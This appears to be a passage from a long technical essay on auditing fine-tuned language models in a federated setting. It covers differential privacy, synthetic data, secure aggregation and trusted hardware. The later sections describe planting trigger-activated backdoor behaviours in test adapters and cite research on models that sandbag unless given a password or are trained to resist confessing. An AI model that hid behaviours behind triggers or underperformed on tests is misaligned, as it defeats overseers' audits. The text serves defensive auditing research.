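Engineers may see that a phone keyboard's model is performing badly but be unable to read what its users type. For this situation, *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2019) proposes training a second model, a generator, on the same private data and reading its output in place of the users' text.

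The researchers simulated keyboard typing with posts by 342,477 users of the programming site Stack Overflow. They added a bug that joined the first two words of 10% of sentences, so that "i have" became one unknown word. Then they trained a generator only on words outside the keyboard's vocabulary. The generator's most likely words were programming terms such as "regex" and "jsfiddle" without the bug, but "i have" and "i am" with it. An engineer who saw spaces inside supposed single words would know to check how the sentences were being split into words.

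Clients could also help a federated server by training a generator only on the prompts that the base and adapted models answer differently. The generated text should then mostly cover what fine-tuning changed, though this is an extrapolation from the keyboard example.

The keyboard bug was easier to find because it affected a tenth of sentences across all users. Augenstein and colleagues say that problems affecting only a small amount of data need further research. The insurer's form is such a problem, and the generator's privacy protection makes it even harder to find.

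### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can depend on any one participant. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them also contains a certain participant's data. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs O,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

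Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, so a smaller value means stronger privacy. Delta (δ) is a small extra allowance, often around one in a million. Ignoring δ, one participant's data can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely when ε is 1, and nearly 3,000 times as likely when ε is 8. The keyboard generators had an ε of 9.22, which permits a ratio of about 10,000.

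Procedures usually achieve this by capping each participant's contribution and adding random noise. Nothing computed from the released result can weaken the guarantee, so a server can generate any amount of text from a private summary.

The strength of the privacy guarantee also depends on whether a "participant" is a whole client with all its data or a single record. For the insurer, the first definition protects all 10,000 claims as a group, while the second protects only individual claims.

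### Letting clients vote on invented text

*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) points out that training a large generator privately is often too demanding for client hardware. Some newer methods therefore have the server write text and the clients judge it. In *PrE-Text* (2024), clients vote for the synthetic samples that best match their own text. The server adds up the votes under secure aggregation and produces variations on the winners. After several rounds, a language model expands the winning samples into a larger collection.

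*Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents POPri, a method that also trains the generator on the clients' judgements. In one set-up, the generator on the server answers each of 1,800 prompts ten times. Each client scores all 18,000 answers by their average similarity to its own texts, scales its vector of scores down to a length of at most 1, and adds noise. The server then trains the generator to prefer the highest-scoring answer to each prompt over a middling one.

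They measured quality by training a small language model on the synthetic text and testing how often it predicted the next token in real biology abstracts:

| Training text | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None beyond its original training | 60.6% |
| Synthetic text from earlier voting methods such as PrE-Text, ε = 1 | 66.3% |
| Synthetic text from POPri, ε = 1 | 68.6% |
| Real abstracts, without privacy | 72.2% |

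POPri closed about two-thirds of the gap, which is impressive at such a low ε. But the collection consisted of about 57,000 biology abstracts, each counted as a client. An average over such similar texts is weak evidence about whether one unusual client's text is reflected in the output.

The experiments by Wang and colleagues look more like the insurer's federation, since their clients are organisations and their guarantee covers single records. In one test, 20 clients held 2,250 medical abstracts each. One client trained the generator and the others voted on its output. At ε = 8, a classifier trained on the synthetic text recognised abstracts about chemicals and drugs with 62% accuracy without voting and 80% with it. However, the abstracts were spread evenly among the clients, whereas in the insurer's federation only one client has the claim forms.

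Voting can also mislead when none of the candidates is relevant. Hou and colleagues give the example of a client whose text is all in Spanish but who must score candidates written in English. Likewise, the insurer would have to give its best scores to the nearest claim letters, even if none of the 18,000 candidates looked like its form. The operator might learn more from a "none of these" answer than from the scores.

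### Why the insurer's form disappears

Suppose the guarantee covers whole clients, and let O be the event that the synthetic text contains a form with the insurer's field names. If the insurer stayed away, the generator would hit on those names by pure chance, say once in a billion runs. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the probability with the insurer taking part is at most

2.7 × 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million. Even ε = 8 allows only about four in a million. The guarantee rules out the very output the operator hopes for, and a better generator can't change that.

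The limit on ordinary claim letters is looser. If the generator would include some in 10% of runs without the insurer, then with the insurer it can include them in at most 27% of runs at ε = 1, and ε = 8 sets no limit. The generated text can therefore cover common subjects but not details that only one client has.

With ten clients, even common subjects may drown in the noise. Xu, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *DP-FedLoRA*, give a standard formula for its size:

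σ = S × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

Here σ is the typical size of the noise and S is the most that one participant can change the total. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, σ is about 5.3 times S. In a single round of POPri, S is 1, and the insurer's contribution is spread over 18,000 scores, so it typically changes each score by less than 0.01. Ten clients in perfect agreement would add less than 0.1 to each score, against noise of 5.3, while 57,000 would add about 400. Client-level privacy therefore needs many more clients than a federation of ten organisations has.

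The same inequality applies to the adapted model if it was trained with client-level privacy, because the model is also an output. Such a model would be very unlikely to have learned a behavior that depends on the insurer's form, so the server would have little to find. The difficulty arises when the synthetic text has stronger privacy protection than the model.

A guarantee that covers only single records protects each customer's details without hiding the form's layout, because removing one claim still leaves 9,999 others on the same form. Xu and colleagues apply this kind of guarantee to training itself, where each client caps its own B and A and adds noise to them. A model trained this way could still pick up the insurer's habit, and synthetic text generated under the same kind of guarantee could in principle show the form.

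In practice, private synthetic text often loses specific details. *ContinuousBench* (Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a collection of texts about invented creatures, in which each fact appeared in about 200 records. A model trained on synthetic text made without privacy protection learned many of these facts, but the leading private methods generally failed to preserve them, even at ε = 100. The insurer's field codes are as arbitrary as the creatures' attributes, so they would probably be lost too. The general look of a claim form is more likely to be preserved, and that could still point the operator towards using forms as probe inputs.

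In *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings*, Bao, Chang and colleagues (2026) describe a method that deliberately excludes rare text. They observe that differential privacy alone doesn't stop an output from resembling somebody's unusual text, since the same output might have been just as likely without that person. Their method converts each text into a vector that represents its meaning, groups nearby vectors, and discards small groups before generating any synthetic text. In most of their tests, which used collections of about a million texts, a text counted as infrequent if fewer than 100 texts lay close to it. At ε = 4, the synthetic text came reasonably close to 82% of the texts in a chatbot collection, not counting the infrequent ones.

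Bao and colleagues assume that each user holds one text. If each of the insurer's 10,000 claims counted as a separate user, they would probably form a large group and be kept, but if the whole insurer counted as one user with one text, its form would be lost.

### Clients run the comparison themselves

Clients receive the shared adapter in each round, so they can run both the base model and the fine-tune on their real prompts and report only what changed, instead of helping the server imitate their text.

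The server would first send clients a list of either a crosscoder's features or the strongest directions of the aggregated update, each with a threshold based on public text. Each client would count how many of its prompts exceed the threshold for each feature or direction, add noise to the counts, and upload them through secure aggregation. This proposal combines existing methods, so how well it would work is uncertain.

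Noisy counts look useful if the privacy guarantee covers single records. If each claim can add to at most ten counts, removing one claim changes the list of counts by a Euclidean distance of at most √10, or about 3.2, so at ε = 1 each count needs noise of about 17. A feature that changes on 9,000 of the insurer's claims would stand out clearly. If the guarantee had to hide the whole insurer, each client could contribute little more than a yes or no. Even for a single feature, one "yes" among ten clients would be too small to detect against noise of 5.3.

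Suppose the totals show that feature 812 changes on about 9,000 private prompts and on almost no public ones. The operator still doesn't know what those prompts say or who holds them, but can now score new candidates by how strongly they activate feature 812. That feature may respond to coded fields even when the overall activation difference has stopped improving. The list should also include directions from the weight update, since a crosscoder trained on public text may have no feature for the form.

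The operator could also ask clients for a simple count, for example of how many claims each model denies on the client's own prompts. The operator would already have to suspect a difference in denials, but the count needs no interpretation.

Because the server chooses what to measure, it could send a direction that responds to a particular person's name and learn from the count whether the clients hold records about that person. Noise calibrated to one record gives less protection to someone with 50 claims. Repeated questions also weaken the privacy guarantee, since ten questions at ε = 1 can add up to ε = 10. Clients should therefore approve the list of directions in advance and limit the total ε.

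Even with secure aggregation, a server can estimate a single client's update by subtraction. *FedAttr* (Zhang, Guo and Huang, 2026) does this to find which clients trained on watermarked documents in breach of a licence. The server requests the summed updates of random groups, some that include a given client and some that don't, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a noisy but unbiased estimate of that client's update. In tests with federated LoRA, the method identified every offending client within five rounds, with no false positives.

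The analysis shows that larger groups leak less about each client. In a federation of ten, a group can contain at most eight others, so the protection would be weak. A server could use the same estimate to examine the insurer's adapter without the dilution from averaging, but this would remove much of the privacy that secure aggregation is meant to provide.

### Audits in a protected environment

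A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer's hardware. The processor encrypts the memory there so that even the machine's owner can't read it, and issues a signed statement identifying the program that is running. Clients inspect the audit program beforehand, and release the key to their encrypted prompts only after checking that the statement identifies the same program.

The audit can then use the real triggers instead of guessing them. It can run the insurer's claims through both models, compare the denial rates, and return two numbers. It can also train the control fine-tune that the server couldn't train earlier, using the insurer's prompts paired with the base model's answers.

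The protection depends on both the hardware and the approved program. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such hardware, for example by observing memory traffic or power use, and the program may contain a flaw. The report can also leak text, since an auditing agent that writes free-form summaries might quote a claimant's letter. It's safer to allow only numbers and fixed categories, or to let the client review the report before it is sent.

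Some clients may not be allowed to send their records elsewhere, even encrypted. They could host the environment themselves and send the operator only the signed report.

### When a good probe is a disclosure

A form with the right field names is a copy of the insurer's form, no matter how the operator produced it. If the operator sampled it from the adapted model, it may also contain a real claimant's name or policy number. Formally, the search adds no information about the clients, because the server already had the update, but it turns the update's millions of unreadable numbers into text that anyone can read.

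Fine-tuned models reproduce material from their training data. In tests by Liu and colleagues, text generated without privacy protection contained many facts that each appeared in about 200 records. The insurer's form appears in thousands of records. Zhang and colleagues describe a watermark made of invented facts, such as a fictitious person's year of birth, which a fine-tuned model memorises and outputs when prompted.

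Details that occur only once are less likely to appear in any given sample, but they can still leak. Augenstein and colleagues warn that generative models tend to memorise unique training examples. *Position* (2026), a paper on privacy claims about synthetic data, argues that rare or atypical records are more likely than common ones to be memorised or reconstructed. The adapters can also help a curious server work out whether a particular record was in the training data, although Jiang and colleagues note that whole texts are harder to rebuild from gradients because words are discrete.

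The other nine clients also hold both models, so if the operator can recover a claimant's details by searching, they can too. This is a good reason for the operator to search first. The clients should agree beforehand on who may read the generated text and how long the operator may keep it.

The operator can also clean the probes by replacing every name, address and number with an invented one, which removes most personal details, and then run the models again. If the behaviour persists, the operator can delete the original probes. Otherwise, the behaviour may depend on one of the replaced details, such as a garage's name, and the operator should ask the client before going further. Cleaning doesn't protect the form itself, so a public report should describe the type of form rather than reproduce it.

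Synthetic text made under differential privacy needs fewer precautions, but the operator should still test it for privacy leaks. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) examines what such text reveals about the membership of subgroups, including rare ones.

### Clients with a reason to misreport

Most of these protocols assume that everyone follows the rules, even if they are curious about each other's data. An insurer that fears a regulator may break the rules by declaring "customer service" instead of claims, leaving its refused claims out of a comparison, or uploading counts of zero. Secure aggregation and noise make this hard to catch, because the server never sees any one client's true answer.

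The weight update partially checks what clients declare, since a client can't easily hide a learned behavior in the update without weakening that behavior. If the words read from the update include "claim" and "excess" but no client has declared insurance, at least one declaration is incomplete. The operator can then write probes about insurance claims or ask all ten clients the same follow-up question.

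A client might also report hugely exaggerated counts for an unrelated feature to divert attention from itself, which would waste the operator's time. Cryptographic checks can enforce a cap on each upload without revealing its contents, but they can't verify that the counts within the cap are true.

A protected environment can prove which program ran, but not that the client gave it honest data. Before training, each client could register a fingerprint of its files, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, and the audit could recompute it later. That would stop the insurer from removing awkward claims after registration. The insurer could still register one set of files and train on another, unless the training also ran inside the protected environment on the registered files.

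## Testing whether a probe set is good enough

When a search stops turning up new differences, the operator can't tell whether the adapted model has no more hidden behaviours or the probe set can't trigger them. Grading the differences already found doesn't settle this, because such grades can't show what a method missed, as Kempf and colleagues acknowledge about their own evaluation. The operator needs test models in which someone else has hidden a behaviour and can check whether the operator found it. Nobody seems to have run such a test on a federated model, though most parts of the test have precedents.

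### Planting behaviours, from a topic to a string

The test keeps a behaviour fixed and makes its trigger steadily narrower. Petrowitsch and colleagues did this on a small scale with their whale models, one triggered by classical music and the other by «DEPLOY-7». A fuller version could use an invented parcel company, whose adapter learns to recommend refusing compensation in response to:

1. any message about a parcel;
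2. a complaint about a parcel that asks for a decision;
3. such a complaint on any kind of form;
4. such a complaint on a form with coded field names;
5. such a complaint on one in-house form with exact field names.

Insurance would be a poor choice of subject here, because the operator has already tuned the probe set to it.

The training data should include near-misses with normal answers, or an adapter meant for the fifth level may respond to any complaint. In the music-triggered whale model, 252 of the 2,375 training examples were near-misses about other genres and artists. Real clients like the insurer may have no near-misses in their data, so it makes sense to also train a version without near-misses.

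The operator then has to measure what each adapter responds to. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, count how often a planted behaviour appears on prompts with the trigger and on matched prompts that lack only the trigger. One of their models favours a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, so the matched prompts change only the patient's gender. Running each parcel adapter on prompts from all five levels would show which level it really belongs to.

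The training method also affects the result. Wang and colleagues compared two models that had learned the same behaviour and both showed it 71% of the time. The logit lens produced relevant words less often for the model that had started to repeat itself in ordinary chat. In AuditBench, the set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, Sheshadri and colleagues found that average success across tools ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending on the training method.

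Wang and colleagues recommend training on pairs of better and worse answers, which keeps a model closer to its base than training on written answers does. For the server's test, matching the clients' training seems more important. If the clients train on written answers, the planted client should too, with the same learning rate and number of steps.

### Blending a plant into the aggregate

The planted adapter, with factors B\* and A\*, then needs a realistic client weight. If the server holds the correct average ΔW and the weight is a tenth, the test update is

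ΔW_test = 0.9ΔW + 0.1B\*A\*

Wang and colleagues weaken their planted adapters in a similar way, by scaling them towards the base model, although their aim is to preserve the model's general abilities. A server that averages the factors separately has to add the planted factors before multiplying:

(0.9B̄ + 0.1B\*)(0.9Ā + 0.1A\*) = 0.81B̄Ā + 0.09(B̄A\* + B\*Ā) + 0.01B\*A\*

As with the insurer's factors, the plant's own product keeps only a hundredth of its strength.

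This shortcut simulates a single round. To simulate fifty, the operator would have to run federated training with the parcel company and nine simulated clients, using public text and the federation's own settings. That takes much more compute, but doing it for a few adapters at each level would show whether the shortcut gives similar results.

If averaging has erased a planted behavior, failing to detect it shouldn't count as a miss. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a useful entry rule in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, and their models did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A model qualified only if the password raised its score on at least one test by at least 10 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant on 100 questions. The operator could similarly require the blended model to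 refuse compensation at least 10 percentage points more often with the trigger than without it.

### Running the procedure blind

An auditor who doesn't know what was planted then runs the whole procedure, from reading the update to reporting a behaviour. Some of the aggregates should contain no plant. Each auditor should receive only one aggregate, because subtracting one test update from another would largely cancel the real clients' contribution and expose the plants.

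Sheshadri and colleagues point out that human auditors can't repeat a test once they know the answers, so they ran an agent instead, 16 times on each model with each set of tools. The operator could do the same, but should tune the agent on different plants from those used for the final score.

Suppose the operator builds twelve ladders like the parcel company's, each for a different invented client, and all 60 plants survive averaging. The results below are invented, and each number is out of 12.

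| Trigger | A probe met the condition | The difference stood out | The auditor described the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any message on the topic | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| A complaint that asks for a decision | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| The same on any form | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| The same on a form with coded fields | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| One exact in-house form | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Plotted against the levels, the last column falls from 75% to zero, and the other columns help explain why. On the broadest triggers, every probe set met the condition, so the three misses came from the analysis and more probes probably wouldn't have helped. No probe set met the condition on the exact forms, but one difference still stood out, perhaps because the model responded weakly to a similar form. The auditor didn't work out what that difference meant.

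Twelve plants per level are enough to show a steep fall in the success rate but not to measure that rate precisely. Finding 9 of 12 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 43% and 95%.

The auditor's reports also need a check for chance matches. A report that the model "has become stricter" would fit many of these plants. The grader can compare each report with the plants from the other eleven ladders. If the reports match those plants nearly as often as the ones from their own ladders, they are too vague to count as discoveries.

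### What blind tests have found so far

Auditing games are a precedent for investigating planted behaviours blind. One team hides a behaviour and another looks for it. The model with 52 false beliefs about reward models comes from one such game. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found its hidden objective.

Auditors did much worse in the game that Taylor and colleagues ran. They received five models, two of them sandbagging and three of them harmless decoys with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, they had classified only one model correctly, having flagged all three decoys and missed one of the sandbaggers. After another 80 person-hours, this time with permission to train the models, they had classified two correctly, fewer than the 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

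The team that built those sandbaggers was trying to fool the auditors, so the sandbagging was probably harder to find than an accidental habit would be. The decoys are more worrying for a federated server, because the other nine clients will unintentionally produce many harmless oddities. Taylor and colleagues stress that their ten models, including five from a trial game, are too few to estimate detection rates.

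Blending plants into a federated average and measuring success as the trigger narrows are both proposals. The closest precedent for the blending is an experiment by Kocher and colleagues, who mixed false facts about baking with up to twice as much unrelated text. They diluted the training data rather than the weights, and they used a broad subject with no trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues varied the trigger but did not dilute the plants.

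### Checking for false alarms

The easiest check is to compare a model with itself. Kassem and colleagues gave two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to Delta-Crosscoder, the dictionary method that puts extra weight on small differences. The features reserved for differences all had relative decoder norms between 0.492 and 0.506, close to the 0.5 of a fully shared feature, and none had a systematic effect when used for steering.

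Comparing a model with an identical copy tests whether the method reports large differences where there are none. This test is fairly easy to pass, because the activation difference is exactly zero on every input. For a method that simply subtracts activations, it mainly checks that both models run with the same software and numerical precision. A real fine-tune gives small differences almost everywhere, and the harder problem is to tell which of them matter.

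Comparing a model with itself is more demanding when the method uses written answers. Two random samples from one model will differ, and a language model asked to find differences may well find some. Kempf and colleagues therefore test each proposed difference on 500 new prompts. They record how often it applies and, when it does, how often it points to the right model. An accuracy of about half is no better than guessing.

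Kassem and colleagues also report a false-positive rate of 0%, but they calculate it from the number of models for which their method found no working feature, which makes it a miss rate. A false positive would be a feature that looks specific to the fine-tune but has no effect on the behaviour. They mention that most of the lower-ranked candidates they tested had no systematic effect, so an operator should test every candidate before reporting it.

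For a stricter check, the operator can build 20 clean aggregates from simulated clients that train on public text, then run the full procedure on each and record its highest score. If the real aggregate were also clean, it would have a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of scoring above all 20. This holds only if the clean aggregates resemble the real one in size, number of rounds and added noise.

The server can't train control fine-tunes without the clients' prompts. Even if it could, Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that a problem would remain, because a model that a client had legitimately taught to discuss whales would probably look much like one with a whale backdoor. Similarly, "denied" and "claim" could rise for an innocent reason if another client runs a help desk for people whose claims an insurer has refused.

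### A coverage score

The operator can also check the probe set directly against the real update. A probe set excites one of the update's input directions if at least one token in it produces an activation whose cosine similarity with the direction, ignoring sign, exceeds a threshold. The coverage score is then

coverage = number of excited directions / total number of directions

Here is a toy update with four directions and a threshold of 0.10:

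| Direction | Strength σ | Highest similarity on any probe | Excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 4 | 0.31 | Yes |
| v₂ | 2 | 0.22 | Yes |
| v₃ | 1 | 0.14 | Yes |
| v₄ | 1 | 0.06 | No |

Coverage is 3/4, or 75%, when every direction counts equally. This unweighted score is safer than one that weights each direction by σ², its share of the update's squared size, because a client with a tenth of the weight may well have its habit in a weak direction like v₄. The weighted score would be 21/22, or 95%, which makes the probe set look nearly complete. To fill the gap, the operator can look for words that align with v₄ and write probes around them.

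The threshold is hard to set. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the closest of a million random activations would be expected to have a similarity of about 0.08 with any given direction by chance, so the threshold should be higher than that. But if a LoRA adapter's A matrix has stayed close to its random initialization, even the true trigger may reach only about 0.06. A probe set could then contain the trigger and still appear to miss the direction. The operator can use the planted behaviours to test the coverage score. If coverage is no higher for the plants the auditor found than for those the auditor missed, the operator should stop using the score.

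A high coverage score doesn't prove that any probe triggered the behaviour. Suppose the insurer's habit requires both a coded form and a request for a decision. If one probe contains a coded form and another asks for a decision, each may excite its own direction, so coverage can reach 100% even though no probe meets the full condition. Counting the pairs of directions that a single probe excites together would catch this example. An update with 160 directions has 12,720 such pairs, which are easy to check by computer, but this test could still miss a condition with three parts.

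The score also applies to one weight matrix at a time, so a high score at an early matrix can't show that attention in later layers combined the parts of a condition.

### What a clean result supports

Suppose the operator draws N independent probes from some collection and finds no hit. If a share q of the collection would produce a hit, the chance of finding none is (1 − q)^N, by the same reasoning as for the chance of at least one. The largest q that would still leave a 5% chance of this result satisfies

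(1 − q)^N = 0.05

For large N, this gives q ≈ −ln(0.05)/N, or about 3/N. With 3,000 clean probes, the 95% upper bound on the hit rate is about one in 1,000, and with 30,000 it is about one in 10,000.

A hit here is a probe on which the comparison detects the behaviour. If planted tests show that the comparison detects a behaviour on only half of the probes that trigger it, the bound on the share of triggering texts doubles to 6/N.

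The probes also have to be independent. A hundred versions of one form give much less information than a hundred separate forms, and an agent that chooses each prompt based on earlier results isn't sampling at random. An operator who wants to quote the bound should set aside a random sample and keep it out of the search.

The bound applies only to the collection that supplied the probes. If 30,000 public claim letters produce no hit, the operator can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 10,000 such letters would produce one. But every prompt at the insurer contains the in-house form, so the hit rate there could be 100%.

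Even a rate of one in 10,000 can matter when a model handles a lot of traffic, since a million prompts would produce about 100 cases. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) presents a way to extrapolate from a manageable set of test queries to the much larger number a deployed model will receive. Its forecasts depend on the test queries resembling real use. It suggests taking them from past usage or a small trial release, but a federated server has neither unless the clients help.

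The clients could draw random samples from their own prompts, run both models on them and report the number of hits. Finding no hits in 3,000 of the insurer's prompts would limit the rate in its traffic to about one in 1,000. If the 3,000 prompts came equally from ten clients, only 300 would be the insurer's, and the bound for its traffic would be 1%. The test could then easily miss a habit that appeared on one claim in 200.

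### When activations are worth the cost

These methods should all be compared with a much simpler one, which gives both models the same prompts and asks a language model how their answers differ. In the version Kempf and colleagues tested, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. The system then groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group as a claim such as "the fine-tuned model gives harmful advice".

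In a comparison, the simpler method was about as accurate as one based on a sparse autoencoder, and it usually gave broader, more readable descriptions. It also worked on two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, where both methods found undocumented changes, including a rise in the share of answers containing tables from 0.7% to 13.9%.

This is good evidence that a server should try the simple method first. Neither method used the models' own activations, so the result doesn't show that those are useless. The autoencoder analysed the activations of a separate model as it read the finished answers. Both methods could therefore detect only what appeared in the answers, and both missed the model that assumed its user was a woman but never mentioned it.

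AuditBench included tools that inspect the internals of the suspect model. On its easiest models, those tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained on example conversations, and they lowered success by three or four percentage points on the models trained more strongly against confessing. These figures may understate what a federated server could gain, because the tools did not use the base model.

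In the sandbagging game, activation-based classifiers detected one sandbagger across many tests, which reading the transcripts had not done. They also falsely flagged the decoys' harmless behavior. Taylor and colleagues still consider them more promising than reading answers alone.

Interpreting activations takes more work than collecting them, especially if the operator trains a crosscoder on 200 million tokens and then has to work out what its features mean. Collecting activations at the end of 1,000 prompts takes one pass over each prompt and no generated text, whereas generating a 500-token answer to each prompt takes half a million steps per model.

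Comparing activations is most likely to be worth the extra effort when the probes come close to a trigger without meeting it. Public claim forms could then guide the server towards the insurer's own forms, much as general Harry Potter prompts pointed towards the Voldemort model's trigger. Once a probe triggers the full behaviour and the behaviour shows in the answers, comparing the answers is enough, and the operator can explain the result to the insurer much more easily.

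The planted tests can show whether this is true of a particular federation. Suppose an auditor who sees only answers finds 9, 7, 3, 0 and 0 of the plants at the five levels, and the full procedure finds 9, 7, 4, 2 and 0. The activations would then have added nothing on broad topics or exact forms, and three plants in between. A gain of three out of 60 could be luck, so the operator should repeat the test with more plants at the third and fourth levels before training a crosscoder.
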